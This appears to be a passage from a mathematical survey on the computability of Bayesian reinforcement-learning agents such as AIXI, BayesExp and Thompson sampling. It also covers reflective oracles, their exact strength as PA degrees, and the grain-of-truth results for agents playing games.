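Leike and Hutter prove Σ⁰₃-hardness for exact agents using a specially built environment. One such environment gives no reward for α. For β, it draws a random number i and then gives a reward of 1 for as long as program n halts on inputs i + 1, i + 2 and so on. β has positive value exactly when program n halts on all but finitely many inputs, which is a Σ⁰₃-complete condition. This argument, like the one for the Π⁰₂ result for the recursive value, works only if the agent prefers α in ties.

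### The same choice in Solomonoff's prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, examine two ways of dealing with the probability that Solomonoff's prior M loses to programs that fall silent. Solomonoff's normalization rescales the prior one symbol at a time:

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ{b} M(xb)

The measure mixture removes the contribution of every program whose output is finite:

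M̄(x) = lim{n→∞} Σ{y of length n} M(xy)

Suppose the earlier program, which prints the result of a fair coin flip and then prints nothing more after a 1, prints zeros forever after a 0. Normalizing this program alone leaves the probability of each first symbol at one half. The second method gives "1" a probability of zero, because no output that starts with 1 goes on forever, and rescaling then gives "0" a probability of one. This is the same kind of error that the iterative agent makes when it ignores a real reward because of what happens afterwards.

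The levels also match. Normalization stays at Δ⁰₂ because it involves only the next symbol and so needs only finitely many sums and ratios of lower semicomputable numbers. The sum that defines M̄ rises with running time but falls as n grows, so a lower bound on M̄(x) has to hold for every n, which makes M̄ Π⁰₂. A predictor needs the conditional probabilities of M̄, which are Δ⁰₃ and, on a specially built machine, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂. Leike and Hutter expect the lower bounds for M̄ to hold for every universal machine but have not proved it.

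An agent can assume that its world continues without raising the level of its value in the arithmetical hierarchy. If it plans with a normalized ξ, which is a measure, its iterative and recursive values are the same. With a computable discount, it can cut off the distant future, and its value stays at Δ⁰₂. The higher level comes from having to determine which programs run forever.

### Agents that know their world, and agents that want to

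AIMU, which is given its environment, has the same level under both definitions because that environment is a measure. This level doesn't change even if the environment's probabilities can only be approximated from below. The probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length sum to one, so lower bounds on all the others give an upper bound on any one of them. A program can improve the lower bounds until the two bounds on that probability are as close as required. This doesn't work for AIXI because the probabilities under ξ sum to an unknown number below one.

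Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents come in two versions. The entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results are hard to predict. It is easily distracted by noise, since a fair coin yields one bit of entropy at every toss even when the agent knows the coin is fair. The information-seeking agent maximizes the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in, so once it knows the coin is fair, it gains nothing from further tosses. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

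Both agents use the normalized mixture, and Leike and Hutter give an example of what can go wrong without it. Two environments are equally likely, and the agent cares only about its next percept. With probability 0.1, action α produces a percept, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. With probability 0.5, action β produces a 0 in both. In all other cases the world ends. Without normalization, α has an entropy of about 0.43 and β has 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. With normalization, α scores 1 bit and β scores 0.

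Over a fixed finite horizon, normalization and logarithms don't raise the level of either agent. With an infinite discounted horizon, Leike and Hutter say they generally get only Δ⁰₄ for the exact agents and Δ⁰₃ for the ε-optimal ones, because entropy, unlike total reward, need not grow with the horizon. But the extra level seems to depend on how one applies the discount. It disappears if the entropy-seeking agent discounts the entropy of each percept separately. With |E| possible percepts, one percept contributes at most log₂|E| bits, so all percepts after step m together contribute at most Γₘ₊₁ · log₂|E|, which tends to zero. The agent can therefore truncate its horizon as AIMU does.

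### A limit-computable agent that keeps exploring

AIXI can stop exploring too early. Leike retells a proof of this by Orseau, in which action β always gives a reward of 1/2 and action α leads through a long series of steps with no reward. If AIXI kept returning to α, its true value at those moments would approach zero, and so would its estimate. But AIXI's beliefs give this environment a fixed positive weight, and β gives 1/2 in it, so the estimate stays away from zero, as in the proof that AIXI is not computable. AIXI must therefore stop taking α at some point. Another environment is identical up to that point, but from then on α leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI no longer takes α there, so it never discovers this reward and its value stays 1/2 below the best possible.

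Lattimore's BayesExp avoids this by regularly checking how much it has left to learn. It uses the effective horizon Hₜ(ε), the number of steps that contain all but a share ε of the remaining discount. At time t, BayesExp calculates how much information it could expect to gain within Hₜ(εₜ) steps. If the gain exceeds εₜ, a threshold that shrinks over time, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one action as AIXI would. It has to explore for a whole horizon because a good reward may come only after many steps without reward.

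When BayesExp acts like AIXI, it has little left to learn, so its estimates of how much reward other policies would earn are nearly right, and its choice is nearly optimal. The share of time it spends exploring tends to zero if Hₜ(εₜ)/(t · εₜ) does. Roughly, this is because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information in total, and each exploration phase is expected to yield at least εₜ of it. There can therefore be at most on the order of 1/εₜ phases by time t, each lasting Hₜ(εₜ) steps. With geometric discounting, εₜ = 1/√t satisfies the condition.

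Leike and Hutter make BayesExp limit computable by replacing its AIXI component with a policy within 2⁻ᵗ of optimal at time t, and its information-seeking component with one within εₜ/2. These errors tend to zero, so Lattimore's argument still works.

They leave the test for exploration unchanged, but it has the same problem as a tie. If the available information is exactly εₜ, the estimates may keep crossing the threshold forever. The same remedy works here. The agent may decide either way when the true amount is between εₜ and 2εₜ, and it changes its decision only when the estimate has crossed the whole band. Its decision then settles, and the rest of the argument is unaffected.

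The resulting agent is still weakly asymptotically optimal. If hₖ is its history at step k, then in every computable stochastic environment, with probability one,

(1/t) · Σ{k=1…t} (V∗(hₖ) − V^π(hₖ)) → 0

where V^π is the value of the agent's own policy. This permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare. An agent that loses the maximum value at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an average loss of only 0.001 after a million steps.

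The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't know which is which. If it chooses wrongly, the best possible value from then on is 0, so its shortfall is also 0 and the guarantee holds. An exploring agent that falls into a trap at its first step can therefore still be asymptotically optimal.

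### Whether stronger optimality costs a level

For most of these agents, exact optimality raises the upper bound by one level:

| Agent | Exact | Nearly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| Knowledge-seeking, fixed horizon | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| BayesExp | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Iterative AIXI | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |

The iterative agent is a level above standard AIXI but is no better at anything standard AIXI tries to do. Weak asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks, can be achieved at the same level as ε-optimal AIXI. It cannot be achieved at a lower level, at least by deterministic agents, because the environment μ from the proof that AIXI is not computable can be built around any computable policy, and an agent that follows the policy there has a shortfall of 1 at every step.

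Thompson sampling, which randomizes, has a different guarantee. It draws an environment from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class, whatever the discount, whereas BayesExp needs an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t. Leike's table of agents gives no level for Thompson sampling, but replacing the best policies with nearly optimal ones should make its action probabilities limit computable.

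Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to zero with probability one. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy achieves this in all computable environments, and an oracle would not help. The environment might change at any time, so the agent has to keep exploring, and it loses reward whenever it explores and nothing has changed.

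## Reflective oracles and their exact strength

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict machines in its world that are as powerful as the agent itself. Ordinary oracles cannot do this, but a reflective oracle can because it may answer at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Some reflective oracles lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy, some are limit computable, and some are too weak to solve the halting problem, but none is computable.

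### Why a stronger oracle is not enough

Turing's argument also rules out an oracle with fixed answers that decides halting for all machines, including those that consult it, since such a machine could ask about itself and do the opposite. The argument doesn't apply to the ordinary halting oracle only because that oracle's answers are limited to programs that have no oracle. A machine with this oracle can search for an input on which a program p never halts by asking about each input in turn. In general, the oracle cannot determine whether that search ends, because the search itself uses the oracle.

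A second, stronger oracle can decide whether machines that use the first oracle halt, but not whether machines that use the second one do. By Post's theorem, each new oracle in this series can decide statements with one more quantifier, and the series has no last member. Even an oracle that combined all the finite levels could not decide whether the machines that use it halt.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for prediction. For any deterministic oracle A, we can form a mixture of all the semimeasures that are lower semicomputable with A, but a machine with A can only approximate the mixture's conditional probabilities in the limit. An oracle for the halting problem of machines with A makes these probabilities computable. However, it also enlarges the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the conditional probabilities of the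 new mixture are not computable with the new oracle.

In game theory, players have to predict opponents who are predicting them. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both are deterministic and predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would always have chosen differently. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that giving both players a halting oracle does not help, because neither can predict a machine that uses the oracle.

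### Answers at random

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about machines that can flip coins and query the same oracle. A query consists of a machine T and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and the question is roughly whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answer is always 1 or 0, but it may be random, with a fresh draw for each call. A table of the probability that each query is answered 1 therefore describes the oracle completely.

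In the version that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use, T also receives an input x. Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

- O(T, x, p) = 1 whenever T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p
- O(T, x, p) = 0 whenever T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p

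Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5. The definition leaves its answers open for p from 0.3 to 0.5. If T halts with probability one, the answer is open only when p equals the probability that T outputs 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues require correct answers only about machines that halt with probability one in their main text, and give the wider definition in an appendix. The appendix also gives each machine a single cutoff q, such that the oracle answers 1 for p below q and 0 for p above it. In the example, q lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the oracle answers as if T always halted and output 1 with probability q. This completes T's semimeasure, and a machine can find q to any precision by binary search. Leike and colleagues' definition doesn't require a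 cutoff, so an oracle may answer 0 at p = 0.35 and 1 at p = 0.45.

We can now revisit the machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let T ask whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. A standard programming technique lets T refer to its own text. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

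- If r is greater than 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then answer 0, so r is 0, which is a contradiction.
- If r is less than 1/2, the oracle must by the same reasoning answer 1, so r is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If r is 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer as it likes.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with probability 1/2. If T asked about the threshold 1/3 instead, the only consistent value would be r = 2/3.

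The argument would fail if a machine could read r directly, because the machine could then output 1 when r is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and no value of r would be consistent. But a machine can only estimate r by sampling the oracle's answers, and when r is near 1/2 the estimate is above 1/2 in some runs and below it in others. The machine's output probability therefore changes gradually with r, and at some value of r it is exactly 1/2.

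Other machines leave the oracle's answer undetermined even though they always halt. A machine that queries the oracle with the same question about itself and outputs the answer will output 1 with probability r. Since r can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1, one reflective oracle may predict that this machine outputs 1 and another that it outputs 0, and both predictions are correct.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

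An oracle must satisfy infinitely many such conditions at once, and its answer about one machine may depend on its answers about many others. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

They treat a machine partway through a run as a machine in its own right, so each step leads from one machine to another. An assignment gives every machine T a number e(T) between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that T outputs 1. It also gives every query a number r(T, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. From any assignment one gets a set of revised assignments (r′, e′) by these rules:

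- r′(T, p) is 1 if e(T) > p, 0 if e(T) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- If T has halted with output 1 or 0, e′(T) is that output.
- If T's next step leads to the machine N, e′(T) = e(N).
- If T flips a coin that leads to N with probability c and to N′ otherwise, e′(T) = c · e(N) + (1 − c) · e(N′).
- If T makes a query that the oracle answers 1 with probability r, and continues as N after a 1 and as N′ after a 0, e′(T) = r · e(N) + (1 − r) · e(N′).

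A fixed point is an assignment that is one of its own revisions. At a fixed point, e(T) is at least the probability that T outputs 1 within t steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. This follows by induction on t, since each rule passes the bounds back from later machines to earlier ones. The bounds hold for every t, so e(T) is a cutoff of the required kind and r describes a reflective oracle. For a machine that loops forever without flipping coins or making queries, the rules require only that e have the same value at every step. The freedom in the definition arises because any value will do.

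The contrary machine shows why a revision has to be a set. The revised answer is 1 if r is below 1/2 and 0 if r is above 1/2. A graph of the revised answer against r would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal, where the two are equal. But every answer is permitted at r = 1/2, which adds a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture, and Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The extended theorem applies here because the space of assignments is compact and convex, each set of revisions is nonempty, closed and convex, and limits of permitted revisions are permitted.

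The theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues give one for any finite list of queries whose machines make oracle calls only about one another. For n queries whose machines each make at most B calls, they construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give consistent answers.

With more than two output symbols, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each symbol may produce probabilities that don't sum to one. For a machine that never outputs a, b or c, an oracle might set the cutoff for each symbol at 0.5, and the completed probabilities would sum to 1.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires the cutoffs for each machine and input to sum to one. In its existence proof, e(T) is a probability distribution over the symbols. Weighted averages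 of distributions are also distributions, so the rest of the proof is almost unchanged.

### A program that converges to an oracle

Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. They number all queries and define a k-partial oracle, which assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries, each a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A program can test a partial oracle by running the machines in those queries for k steps. When a machine calls the oracle, the program gives each answer with slightly less than its stated probability and stops the run in the remaining cases. It also stops the run if the machine calls the oracle on a query outside the first k. These runs give lower bounds on each machine's output probabilities, and the program rejects the partial oracle if the bounds show that one of its answer probabilities violates the definition of a reflective oracle.

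The partial oracles form a tree in which a (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if their answer probabilities on shared queries differ by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Each level has finitely many candidates. The program descends through candidates that pass the test, and backtracks when a candidate has no acceptable extension. It never returns to a candidate whose extensions it has exhausted, so it changes its choice at each level only finitely often. Its choices settle on an infinite branch, and the answers along this branch converge to a reflective oracle. Nobody can tell when a level has settled, because a candidate may have extensions for a million levels and then run out.

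Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. However, the search is guaranteed to continue forever only if the tree has an infinite branch. To show that it has one, they take a reflective oracle and round its probabilities, and they still need the fixed-point theorem to prove that this oracle exists.

The convergence proof also requires that the lower bounds never fall as k grows, which depends on how much probability the program withholds. Suppose the stated answer probability is 5/8 at k = 3 and 9/16 at k = 4. Wyeth and colleagues withhold 2⁻ᵏ from each answer, so the program gives the answer 1 with probability 5/8 − 1/8 = 1/2 at k = 3 and 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2 at k = 4. In the 2016 paper, the program withholds half as much, and its bound drops from 9/16 to 17/32. The later version corrects this error.

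The program also finds oracles with cutoffs, for any finite set of symbols, by making further checks on the finite list of answers. For each symbol, the probability of answering 1 must not rise as p increases, and it may differ from 0 and 1 at no more than one listed value of p. For each machine and input, the program finds the largest p for each symbol at which the answer is 1 with certainty, and rejects the candidate if these values sum to more than one. It also rejects the candidate if the smallest values of p at which the answer is 0 with certainty sum to less than one. As k grows, both sums converge to the sum of the cutoffs, which must therefore be one.

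### Which oracle

Other reflective oracles are not limit computable. Let L be a machine that loops forever on every input. The definition allows any answer about L, so an oracle may answer 1 about L on input n if program n halts on every input, and 0 if it does not. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to some queries in advance and choose the rest so that they satisfy the definition. Therefore, some reflective oracle gives these answers about L. It solves a Π⁰₂-complete problem, so it is not limit computable.

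This construction does not depend on the problem, so the answers about L could encode any set of numbers, including one outside the arithmetical hierarchy. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability measure on infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all of them, because there are uncountably many measures and only countably many machines.

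Reflectivity alone therefore does not determine an oracle's place on the arithmetical hierarchy. The level of an agent built on a reflective oracle depends partly on which oracle is chosen, and this choice also affects what the agent believes about machines that never halt.

### Weaker than the halting problem

Limit-computable reflective oracles cannot be used to solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If machines with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle O could solve the halting problem, they could compute any limit-computable number to within 1/3, by checking whether its successive approximations will ever again change by more than a given amount. A machine T could then estimate the probability with which O predicts that T outputs 1, and output the opposite. Because T's output would be certain, O would have to predict it with probability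 0 or 1. T could tell these apart despite an error of 1/3, so O's prediction would always be wrong, contradicting the assumption that O is reflective.

The published statement of this result needs a small correction. It requires a machine to output 1 with probability above 1/2 if program p halts and below 1/2 if it does not. A machine that runs p and outputs 1 when p halts meets this requirement without an oracle. When p does not halt, the machine should instead have to output 0 with probability above 1/2, as the proof requires.

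Wyeth and colleagues list the computability of reflective oracles as a subject for further work. The derivation below uses standard theorems from computability theory to locate the oracles' strength more precisely. It does not rely on a published result about reflective oracles.

We write an oracle's table as one infinite sequence of bits by expanding every answer probability in binary and interleaving the digits. A set of infinite bit sequences is a Π⁰₁ class if some program that reads a sequence bit by bit eventually rejects every sequence outside the set and never rejects one inside it. The tables of reflective oracles form such a class. For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.7, but the table gives the answer 1 at p = 0.6 with probability 0.99, when that probability should be 1. A program can follow T through all its coin flips and all possible oracle answers, adding up the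 probability of the runs that have output 1. The total eventually passes 0.6, and finitely many digits of the table are enough to show that the answer probability is below 1. The program then rejects the table.

This works only with the wider definition. If the definition covered only machines that halt with probability one, the program would first have to confirm that T does so, which it cannot do in finitely many steps. The program can, however, detect any violation of the cutoff requirement. A table violates it when the answer at some p is not certainly 1 and the answer at some larger p is not certainly 0, and finitely many digits are enough to establish both facts.

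Reflective oracles exist, so the class is nonempty and the low basis theorem applies to it. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved this theorem in 1972. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) states it as the result that every nonempty Π⁰₁ class has a member "of low degree". A set or sequence X is low if an oracle for the ordinary halting problem can decide which programs halt when they consult X. The halting problem for programs that consult X is always at least as hard as the ordinary one, so a low X is as weak as possible in this respect.

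The proof goes through the programs that consult a table, one at a time. The tables in the class on which the first program never halts form another Π⁰₁ class. If this smaller class is nonempty, we keep only its members. Otherwise the program halts on every table we still have, and we keep them all. A halting oracle can decide which case holds, because the space of bit sequences is compact, so if a Π⁰₁ class is empty, the program that rejects tables has rejected all of them after finitely many steps. We then do the same for each later program. Compactness also guarantees that some table survives every step, and the halting oracle decides which programs halt when they consult this table.

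Some reflective oracle therefore has a low table. A low table cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, the halting problem for programs that consult it would be at least as hard as the one for machines with a halting oracle, which no halting oracle can decide. A low table is also limit computable, because a halting oracle can determine each of its bits. If a program can approximate something in the limit using a low table, another program can do so without it. The halting problem is stronger than any low table, but the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't show this because both are in Δ⁰₂.

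By the hyperimmune-free basis theorem, some reflective oracle is also weak in a different sense, in that every function computable from it stays below some computable function. The halting problem lacks this property, since a program with access to it can compute the longest time that any halting program of a given length runs, and no computable function bounds that time. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* notes that a set with this property cannot compute any incomputable limit-computable set. A reflective oracle with this property is therefore not limit computable, because no reflective oracle is computable.

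### Stronger than any program

Leike and colleagues mention that no reflective oracle is computable. The proof is the same as for the halting problem. If a machine could compute the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, it could compute the oracle's prediction about itself and do the opposite.

A different argument shows how much information every reflective oracle contains. Let ψ be a partial computable function with values 0 and 1, meaning that a program computes ψ(n) but may run forever on some n. Let T be the machine that runs this program on n and outputs the result. At the threshold 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 about T if ψ(n) = 1 and 0 if ψ(n) = 0. If ψ(n) is undefined, the answer probability r can be anything.

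Given the oracle's table, a program can search at the same time for proof that r is above 1/3 and for proof that r is below 2/3. At least one of these bounds holds, so the search always ends. The program outputs 1 if it first proves that r is above 1/3, and 0 if it first proves that r is below 2/3. When ψ(n) is 1, only the first proof exists, and when ψ(n) is 0, only the second. The program therefore computes a function that is defined for every n and agrees with ψ wherever ψ is defined. Testing whether r is above 1/2 wouldn't work, because the test might never end if r were exactly 1/2.

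For some ψ, no computable function can do this. Let ψ(n) be 1 if program n outputs 0 on input n, 0 if it outputs 1, and undefined otherwise. If program m computed a total extension of ψ with values 0 and 1, its output on input m would have to equal ψ(m), which by definition is the opposite of that output.

Logicians call an oracle PA if it can extend every partial computable function with values 0 and 1 in this way. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* gives an equivalent definition: an oracle is PA if it can compute a consistent set of statements that includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and settles every question about the numbers. Every oracle that solves the halting problem is PA, but some PA oracles cannot solve it. According to *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019), an oracle is PA exactly when it can compute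 a member of every nonempty Π⁰₁ class.

Together these results give the exact strength of the weakest reflective oracles. Every table of a reflective oracle is PA, and every PA oracle can compute the table of some reflective oracle. This strength lies strictly between that of a computer and that of a halting oracle.

### What all reflective oracles have in common

Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can approximate a measure's probabilities to any requested precision, then machines can produce it with every reflective oracle. No other measure has this property, which answers a question they ask. The proof again uses the fact that the tables form a Π⁰₁ class.

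Suppose that for every reflective oracle, some machine produces the measure ν with that oracle. The machine may depend on the oracle, but there are only countably many machines. By the Baire category theorem, if countably many closed sets cover a compact space, at least one of them contains a nonempty open subset of it. So there is a single machine T and a fixed string σ such that T produces ν with every reflective oracle whose table begins with σ.

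An ordinary program can then approximate ν without an oracle. It starts with all tables that begin with σ and keeps rejecting those that break the definition. For the tables that remain, it computes T's completed probabilities by the binary search for cutoffs, reading only as many digits as it needs. Eventually all the remaining tables give nearly the same result, because any table that doesn't belong to a reflective oracle is either rejected or agrees with a reflective oracle's table on all the digits read so far. The tables of reflective oracles that begin with σ are never rejected, so the common result is correct to within the requested precision.

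The same proof works for sets of numbers. Every reflective oracle lets a machine compute something that no ordinary program can, but no single incomputable measure or set can be computed from all of them.

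## Agents that model themselves with a reflective oracle

Reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle O to predict its world and choose its actions. Like AIXI, it gives simpler environments more weight, updates the weights on its history and maximizes expected discounted reward. But its environments are the ones that coin-flipping machines with access to O can produce. If such a machine might never answer, O assigns the missing probability to the possible answers. Leike and colleagues prove that a machine with access to O can follow a policy that is exactly optimal under these beliefs. Reflective AIXI can therefore be part of the environment of another agent like it.

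### Choosing without detecting ties

Let V∗(hα) be the value of taking action α after history h and acting optimally from then on. In an environment that O has completed, a machine can estimate each probability by binary search, getting within a thousandth after ten queries to O. It can also ignore rewards in the distant future, because discounting limits how much they can add. It can therefore calculate V∗(hα) to within any chosen error, whereas AIXI's approximations have no such bound on their error.

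Even an error bound is not enough to recognize a tie. Leike and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the comparison into a question about a machine's output. For two actions α and β, they define a machine T that outputs 1 with probability

(V∗(hα) − V∗(hβ) + 1) / 2

and otherwise outputs 0. If the values are 0.51 and 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.505. T can do this although it only has estimates of the values. It draws the digits of a random number u between 0 and 1 one at a time, improves its estimate of the target probability alongside, and stops once it knows which of the two is larger. It outputs 1 if u is smaller. T would run forever only if the two numbers were exactly equal, which has probability zero.

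The agent queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. If α is even slightly better, the oracle must return 1, by the definition of a reflective oracle. If the two actions have equal value, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. The agent can't tell from the answer whether there was a tie. With more than two actions, it compares each in turn with the best one so far.

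If the oracle is limit computable, so are the agent's action probabilities. Reflective AIXI is therefore exactly optimal for its own beliefs with a policy in Δ⁰₂, whereas the general upper bound for exact AIXI is Δ⁰₃.

Leike and colleagues remark that a deterministic optimal policy always exists, but that machines with the oracle typically cannot compute it. For example, an environment could output a random number n and query the oracle on whether the nth machine, given the history so far, takes α with probability above 1/2. If the answer is yes, the environment rewards β, and otherwise it rewards α. If a machine follows a deterministic policy, then when its own number comes up, the oracle determines its action with certainty and the environment rewards the other action, so the policy is not optimal. A randomized policy can be optimal there because taking each action half the time makes the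 two actions equally good.

However, some deterministic policy at Δ⁰₂ is exactly optimal, even in the example above, where no machine with the oracle can compute such a policy. A program can approximate the probability that the randomized policy takes α, switching its choice to β only when the estimate falls below 1/3 and back to α only when it rises above 2/3. The estimates converge, so the program eventually settles on an action that the randomized policy takes with probability at least 1/3. That action is optimal, because every action that an optimal policy takes with positive probability is optimal.

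The lower level in the arithmetical hierarchy therefore comes from the agent's beliefs. Once the oracle has assigned the missing probability, the agent can calculate values with known error bounds and compare them with only one more query. Randomizing instead lets machines with the oracle implement the policy.

Exact AIMU, the agent that knows its environment, is Δ⁰₂, and in some environments it has to solve the halting problem if it must choose α in every tie. If it can choose either action in a tie, a reflective oracle is enough. Consider a program that outputs 1 when it finds a proof that α is better, outputs 0 when it finds a proof that β is better, and runs forever in a tie. Every reflective oracle's table is PA, so it can extend this partial function to one that always gives an answer, and any such extension is an exactly optimal policy. Some of these tables are low, so exact optimality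 in a known computable environment requires less than a halting oracle.

### A class that contains its own optimal agents

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

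Small classes of players that contain their own best replies are easy to find. One such class, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, consists of the players who cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent is one of these players will also behave like one of them. But Leike and colleagues note that if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

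For a class based on a reflective oracle, the mixture of all its environments has to be in the class too. Let N(h) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that the environments give to the percepts in history h. To predict the next percept e after action a, one would normally use N(hae)/N(h). But with a prior such as 2^(−K), the weights are known only from below, so this ratio can rise and fall. Leike and colleagues instead define a machine that outputs e with probability

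N(hae) / C(h)

where C(h) is the probability that the machine's own completed predictions gave to the history so far. The machine refers to its own text and finds C(h) by binary search, so its lower bounds on the quotient never have to fall.

The oracle then completes the machine's predictions. Completion never lowers a probability, so C(hae) is at least C(h) · N(hae)/C(h), which equals N(hae). The completed mixture therefore gives every history at least as much probability as the weighted sum. As a result, the machine's probabilities for the next percept never add up to more than one.

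So the mixture is in the class, and a machine with the oracle can follow an optimal policy for it. Any environment that a machine can build out of such agents is also in the class. Unlike AIXI's class of environments, this one does not have to be widened to include its own optimal agent.

Wyeth and colleagues also prove bounds on the class. With any reflective oracle, it contains every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can approximate to any requested precision. If the oracle is limit computable, every environment in the class has limit-computable conditional probabilities. The class is larger than the lower bound because it contains its own mixture, which, for the same reason as Solomonoff's prior, no ordinary program can approximate to any requested precision. It is smaller than the upper bound because it excludes the limit-computable environment that reports, program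 by program, whether each one halts. A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem.

### Matching Pennies

With a reflective oracle, two players can predict each other consistently even in Matching Pennies. Suppose both players know the game, use the oracle to choose, and care only about the current round. Let p be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and q the probability that the second does.

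The first player gets 1 if the choices match, so its expected payoff is q for heads and 1 − q for tails. Its machine T outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q, and it chooses heads if the oracle answers that q is above 1/2. The second player gets 1 if the choices differ, so by the same calculation it chooses heads if the oracle answers that 1 − p is above 1/2. If q were above 1/2, p would have to be 1, which would make q equal to 0. If q were below 1/2, p would have to be 0, which would make q equal to 1. So q must be 1/2, and p must be 1/2 too, because any other value would make q either 0 or 1.

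This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. Each player maximizes its reward, without a rule for mixing evenly. They mix because the oracle can answer consistently only by randomizing.

Wyeth and colleagues prove the general version. For every computable game, with any number of players and any length, there are machines with the oracle that all play best responses to one another, even after histories that never occur in play.

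Players who know the game but not each other's strategies can also learn to play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show this for Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game by proving that the class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The players must know their own payoffs and see every action. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper claimed this result without properly stating or proving it.

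Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a class. John Nachbar proved that, in games like Matching Pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once:

- players learn to predict each other
- the class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming actions
- each player has a nearly best response in the class
- each randomized policy has a deterministic stand-in, which only takes actions that the randomized policy takes with at least some fixed probability

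The oracle's class violates the last condition. At each step t, one policy in the class queries the oracle for the tth machine's action and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is the tth machine for some t, so at step t it takes an action that the first policy never takes at that step.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. If one adds a small random real number to each payoff, two actions almost never have the same value. Rational players then don't randomize, and in Matching Pennies two such players cannot both predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real perturbations. They add that the oracle completes machines that may not halt, and that this influences the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This is a valid defence of the theorem, but it means the equilibrium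 depends on exact ties between values, which no player with limited precision could verify.

### Players who do not know the game

Bayesian players can fail to reach an equilibrium if they have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the first player of Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but both have a "dogmatic" prior, which gives very high probability to a world where any departure from their own pattern leads to zero reward forever. Each player's pattern still earns some reward, so neither ever departs from it to test this belief. They never approach an equilibrium, even though both have a grain of truth.

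Thompson sampling solves this problem because the players keep exploring as they draw new environments from their beliefs. Leike and colleagues show that for every ε > 0, each player's probability of playing an ε-best response tends to one. This holds in every computable game, including games that are not repeated, and the players need not know at the start that the others exist. If the oracle is limit computable, so are their strategies.

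Convergence in this sense is weaker than reaching an equilibrium in which each player acts optimally after every history. The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond poorly in others. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach or how quickly.

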